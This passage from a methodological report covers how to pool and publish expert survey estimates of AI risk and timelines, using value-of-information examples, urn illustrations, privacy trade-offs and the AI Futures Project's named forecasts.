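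This answers Keith well where the scores are meaningful. Goossens and Cooke would use expert judgment only where related measurements exist. For instance, the spread of a toxic cloud is hard to measure 50 kilometres from its source, but people can measure it at one kilometre and test the experts on that. For AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is a near-term forecast, which is a much weaker test.

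Adamczewski defends combining for a more practical reason, which is that readers who receive several results tend to repeat just one. Six of the seven articles he found quoting the 2023 ESPAI survey's automation dates gave only the earlier date. Publishing a single headline number limits cherry-picking, especially if the organisers choose the pooling rule before they see the answers, but it doesn't make the pooled probability more accurate.

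### Working through a decision

Clemen and Winkler's argument holds for some decisions but not others. Suppose a measure costs 5 and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost 100. If the probability of the disaster is p, the measure's expected net gain is

g(p) = 50p − 5

The measure is worth buying when p is above 10%. For the two panels from the start of the report, the results are:

| | Risk | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it, plus its cost | Net gain |
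|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten experts agree | 20% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Split panel, low group right | 1% | 1 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Split panel, high group right | 39% | 39 | 24.5 | 14.5 |
| Split panel, equal weights | 20% | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A buyer who has to decide now and gives the two groups equal weight should buy the measure in either case. The average of −4.5 and 14.5 is 5, which equals the gain at the average probability because g(p) is a straight line. The arithmetic mean is therefore the right average here. Pooling the split panel by the geometric mean of odds gives 7.4% and a net gain of −1.3, which would wrongly lead this buyer to reject the measure.

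The panels differ if the buyer can first find out which group is right. In the split case, the buyer would then skip the measure if the low group is right and buy it if the high group is right. The expected gain is

½ × 0 + ½ × 14.5 = 7.25

The knowledge is therefore worth 2.25, the difference between 7.25 and 5. It comes from the half of cases in which the buyer avoids wasting 4.5. In the first panel there are no rival groups to choose between, so this knowledge is worth nothing. More generally, if expert i has weight wᵢ and probability pᵢ, the value of learning whose probability is right is

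[w₁ max(g(p₁), 0) + … + wₙ max(g(pₙ), 0)] − max(g(p), 0)

where p is the weighted mean of the probabilities.

Real research rarely settles a dispute completely. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of pointing to the right group, whichever that is. If the study favours the high group, the measure has an expected gain of 10.7. If it favours the low group, the expected gain is −0.7, so the buyer should skip the measure. The overall expected gain with the study is half of 10.7, or 5.35, which makes the study worth only 0.35. A study with less than about a 76% chance of being right would be worth nothing for this decision, because the buyer would buy the measure whatever the result.

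Waiting can also make the measure less effective. A buyer who could learn for certain which group is right would gain from waiting only if the delay reduced the measure's benefit by less than 23%.

If the two groups had said 12% and 28%, both would favour the measure, and learning which was right would not change the decision. The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The fine-particle experts differed enormously, but this did not change the choice about the standard. Here, a gap between 9% and 11% could change the choice, although the loss from choosing wrongly would be small.

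### A spread doesn't show what action can change

The calculation assumed that the measure halves the risk whichever group is right. Readers can't tell from a spread of probabilities whether that is true. One objection in the debate over the 1.6% estimate for AI risk used urns to illustrate this.

Someone first picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it. A dangerous ball means disaster. Each of the three set-ups below gives a 10% chance of disaster, but two ways of reducing the risk have very different effects:

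| Chance of disaster in each urn | Overall risk | After halving the chance of picking the worse urn | After halving the dangerous balls in any urn that isn't almost full of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 9.95% | 5% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 9.96% |

In the third set-up, prevention is worth about as much as in the second if action can influence which urn comes up. Removing balls from either urn barely helps, because one has few dangerous balls to begin with and the other can't be made safe that way. So prevention may still be valuable when experts' answers are very low or very high.

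The same doubt applies to experts. Suppose three-quarters of them think safe AI will almost certainly be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and the rest think it almost certainly won't. They may disagree about a fact of engineering that nobody can change, or they may expect different developers. One side may expect many small groups without safety teams, and the other a few large companies that can easily afford them. In the second case, they disagree about who will build AI, which policy could affect.

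Surveys can ask each expert for the risk with and without a particular measure. Suppose the low group in the split panel thinks the measure would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and the high group thinks it would cut the risk only from 39% to 37%. The average cut is 1.25 percentage points, which is worth 1.25, well below the cost of 5. The measure is then not worth buying, even though the average risk without it is 20%. The question should specify that the government adopts the measure for reasons unrelated to the danger. Otherwise, as in the adversarial collaboration, respondents may treat its adoption as a sign that something alarming has happened.

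### What to publish

A survey can meet both Keith's objections and Adamczewski's concern by giving a headline figure together with enough detail to show what it hides. For the two panels, the main results would fit in a short table:

| | Ten experts at 20% | Five at 1%, five at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% | 7.4% |
| Experts whose own figure favours the measure | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
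| Value of learning which group is right | 0 | 2.25 |

The organisers should publish pooled estimates from at least two pooling rules, because a large gap between them means that the result depends on a few extreme answers or on a deep split among the experts. They should also state how they treated answers of 0% and 100%.

Organisers usually don't know what decisions their readers face, so they can't calculate the value of information for each one. They can instead publish the full spread of estimates, including the share of respondents at or above a series of probabilities, such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. A reader whose break-even point is 10% could then look up what share of experts gave estimates high enough to justify acting. Organisers can publish these shares without deciding whether the respondents form camps. If they fit a mixture model and it identifies camps, they should report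 whether the recommended decision differs between them.

The headline number should appear with some indication of the spread, since many readers will see nothing else. For automation, Adamczewski suggests giving the dates by which it has a 20% and an 80% chance of happening, together with the range of the middle half of experts' answers. He would keep the separate results for tasks and occupations available for readers who want them.

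For an argument with several steps, the report should give the distribution of estimates obtained by multiplying each respondent's own step probabilities, as well as the product of the pooled steps. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, changing the order of multiplying and averaging nearly doubled the arithmetic mean. Readers can't detect such a difference if organisers publish only the median for each step.

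The most useful thing to publish is the table of answers, with one anonymous row per respondent. Each row should record which version of each question the person received, and distinguish questions they skipped from questions they were never asked. Readers can then test other pooling rules, look for links between answers, and apply their own estimates of harms and benefits.

A survey should also publish its analysis code. Adamczewski found that the earlier ESPAI analysis depended on a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. He wrote new code and released it with the source data. His more flexible curves rely on proprietary software, so he also published the fitted curves, which lets others check the later steps without buying the software.

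### Linked answers and privacy

Linking a person's answers makes that person easier to identify. If people commonly use ten values for each question, three answers have 1,000 possible combinations. In a survey of 2,778 people, fewer than three would share each combination on average, and six answers would make most rows unique. Anyone who knows a few of a colleague's answers, perhaps from a podcast, could find that colleague's row and read the rest. Employees of AI companies may have good reason to worry about this, and might give safer answers or refuse to take part.

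The usual ways of anonymising survey data can destroy information needed for individual-level analysis. Swapping answers between respondents removes the links between each person's answers to different questions. Rounding small probabilities to the nearest 5% erases the difference between 0.1% and 2%. It is better to make the personal details less precise, for example by giving "over ten years" of experience instead of an exact figure and a continent instead of a country. Organisers can also publish written comments separately from the numerical rows, because someone's wording may identify them.

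The fine-particle study is a model for small panels. Industrial Economics published the names of all 12 experts but identified their answers only by the letters A to L. Each expert kept the same letter throughout, so readers can see that Expert K, who most doubted that the particles cause deaths, was also the only one to include a threshold below which the particles do no harm. The panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one expert in medicine, so adding disciplines to the charts would have identified the expert in medicine. Even without that information, colleagues might still guess who holds an unusual view.

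Goossens and Cooke want more openness than this. Their principle of accountability requires that reviewers can examine all the data, including the experts' names and assessments. Organisers could largely satisfy it by showing reviewers the named answers in confidence and publishing the anonymous version. For large surveys, they could withhold the most sensitive columns and run calculations for outside researchers on request. Respondents should know before they answer which arrangement will apply.

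### Named forecasts from one group

Forecasters who already argue their views in public can publish their estimates under their own names. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its authors' forecasts separately, but press coverage doesn't always keep them separate. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the group's revised prediction for superintelligence. The article also quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting "around 2030", but didn't explain how the two dates were related.

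In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave separate forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The update also gave their inputs, including a doubling time of four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. If a forecast needed ten doublings at a constant rate, that difference alone would separate their dates by five months. Publishing the inputs lets readers trace part of a disagreement to its source, which they couldn't do from the final dates alone.

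The group also publishes results from different methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their original model relied on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, although nobody knows what length would show that AI could replace human engineers. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were comparing several forecasts of when AI could replace the best human AI researchers:

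| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, filtered to match the latest estimate of AI's effect on research speed | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with software research per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
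| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The first and last dates in the table are about 16 months apart, so the date depends considerably on the choice of method. The five methods share some of their evidence, so they are not five independent confirmations of an early date.

All the authors thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%. That disagreement doesn't affect whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, but it could affect whether to take one that is worthwhile only above 50%.

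Named and dated forecasts also let readers check them against what happened. In August 2026, the group's most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group's November estimate, based on a report by the evaluator METR, was 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues report this miss themselves and list possible reasons for it, including parameters they may have set wrongly.
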